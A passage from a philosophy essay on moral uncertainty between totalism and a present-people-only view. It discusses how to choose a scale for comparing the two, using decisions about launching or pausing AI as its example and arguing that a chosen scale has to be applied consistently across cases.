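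If someone has always cared about present people and is beginning to take totalism seriously, this norm supports setting k at 1, because she can then keep her view of how bad a patient's death is. But she may also firmly believe that hundreds of millions of people should not die for the sake of a theory that is probably false, and the same norm supports keeping that belief, which favors a larger k. So the agreement between totalism and the present-only view about present people's welfare is evidence for a scale, but she has to weigh it against her other judgments. The same is true on Ross's proposal, because the agreement may explain why k = 1 fits most of her judgments but can't guarantee that k = 1 fits them all.

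She should weigh the verdict on AI by how much she trusts it. A judgment about 310 million deaths and trillions of future lives involves numbers nobody can picture. If it conflicts with her judgments about small trades, she has more reason to revise the judgment about AI than to revise those.

### Choosing a scale to suit a verdict

Critics may say that this lets people pick whatever scale gives the answer they want. An AI executive with 10 per cent credence in totalism could set k at 25 and claim that moral uncertainty favours launching now, while a campaigner for a longer pause could set k at a hundredth.

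The reply is that anyone who adopts the scale must use the same k in every other decision. With k at 25, the executive should refuse to give up one life-year of a present person for fewer than 226 life-years for future people, whether the decision is about AI, storing nuclear waste or limiting climate change. If she later became evenly split between the two views, she should still demand 26. If she would accept 10 future life-years for one present life-year when storing nuclear waste, she has made an exception for AI, and her choice of scale is special pleading.

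An appeal to consistency won't refute someone who applies k = 25 everywhere. Whether she is mistaken depends on what fixes comparisons between theories. If shared content fixes them, only one scale is correct and hers is wrong. Greaves and Ord also describe a subjectivist position, on which each person must settle on some scale but many are rationally permissible. A subjectivist could only ask the executive whether she really believes that a present person matters 25 times as much if future people don't count. Critics who distrust every scale could instead act on the theory they find most credible, or try Carr's approach of dividing credence among value functions. Executives and campaigners who use a scale should choose k by considering small cases before they calculate what it implies for AI.
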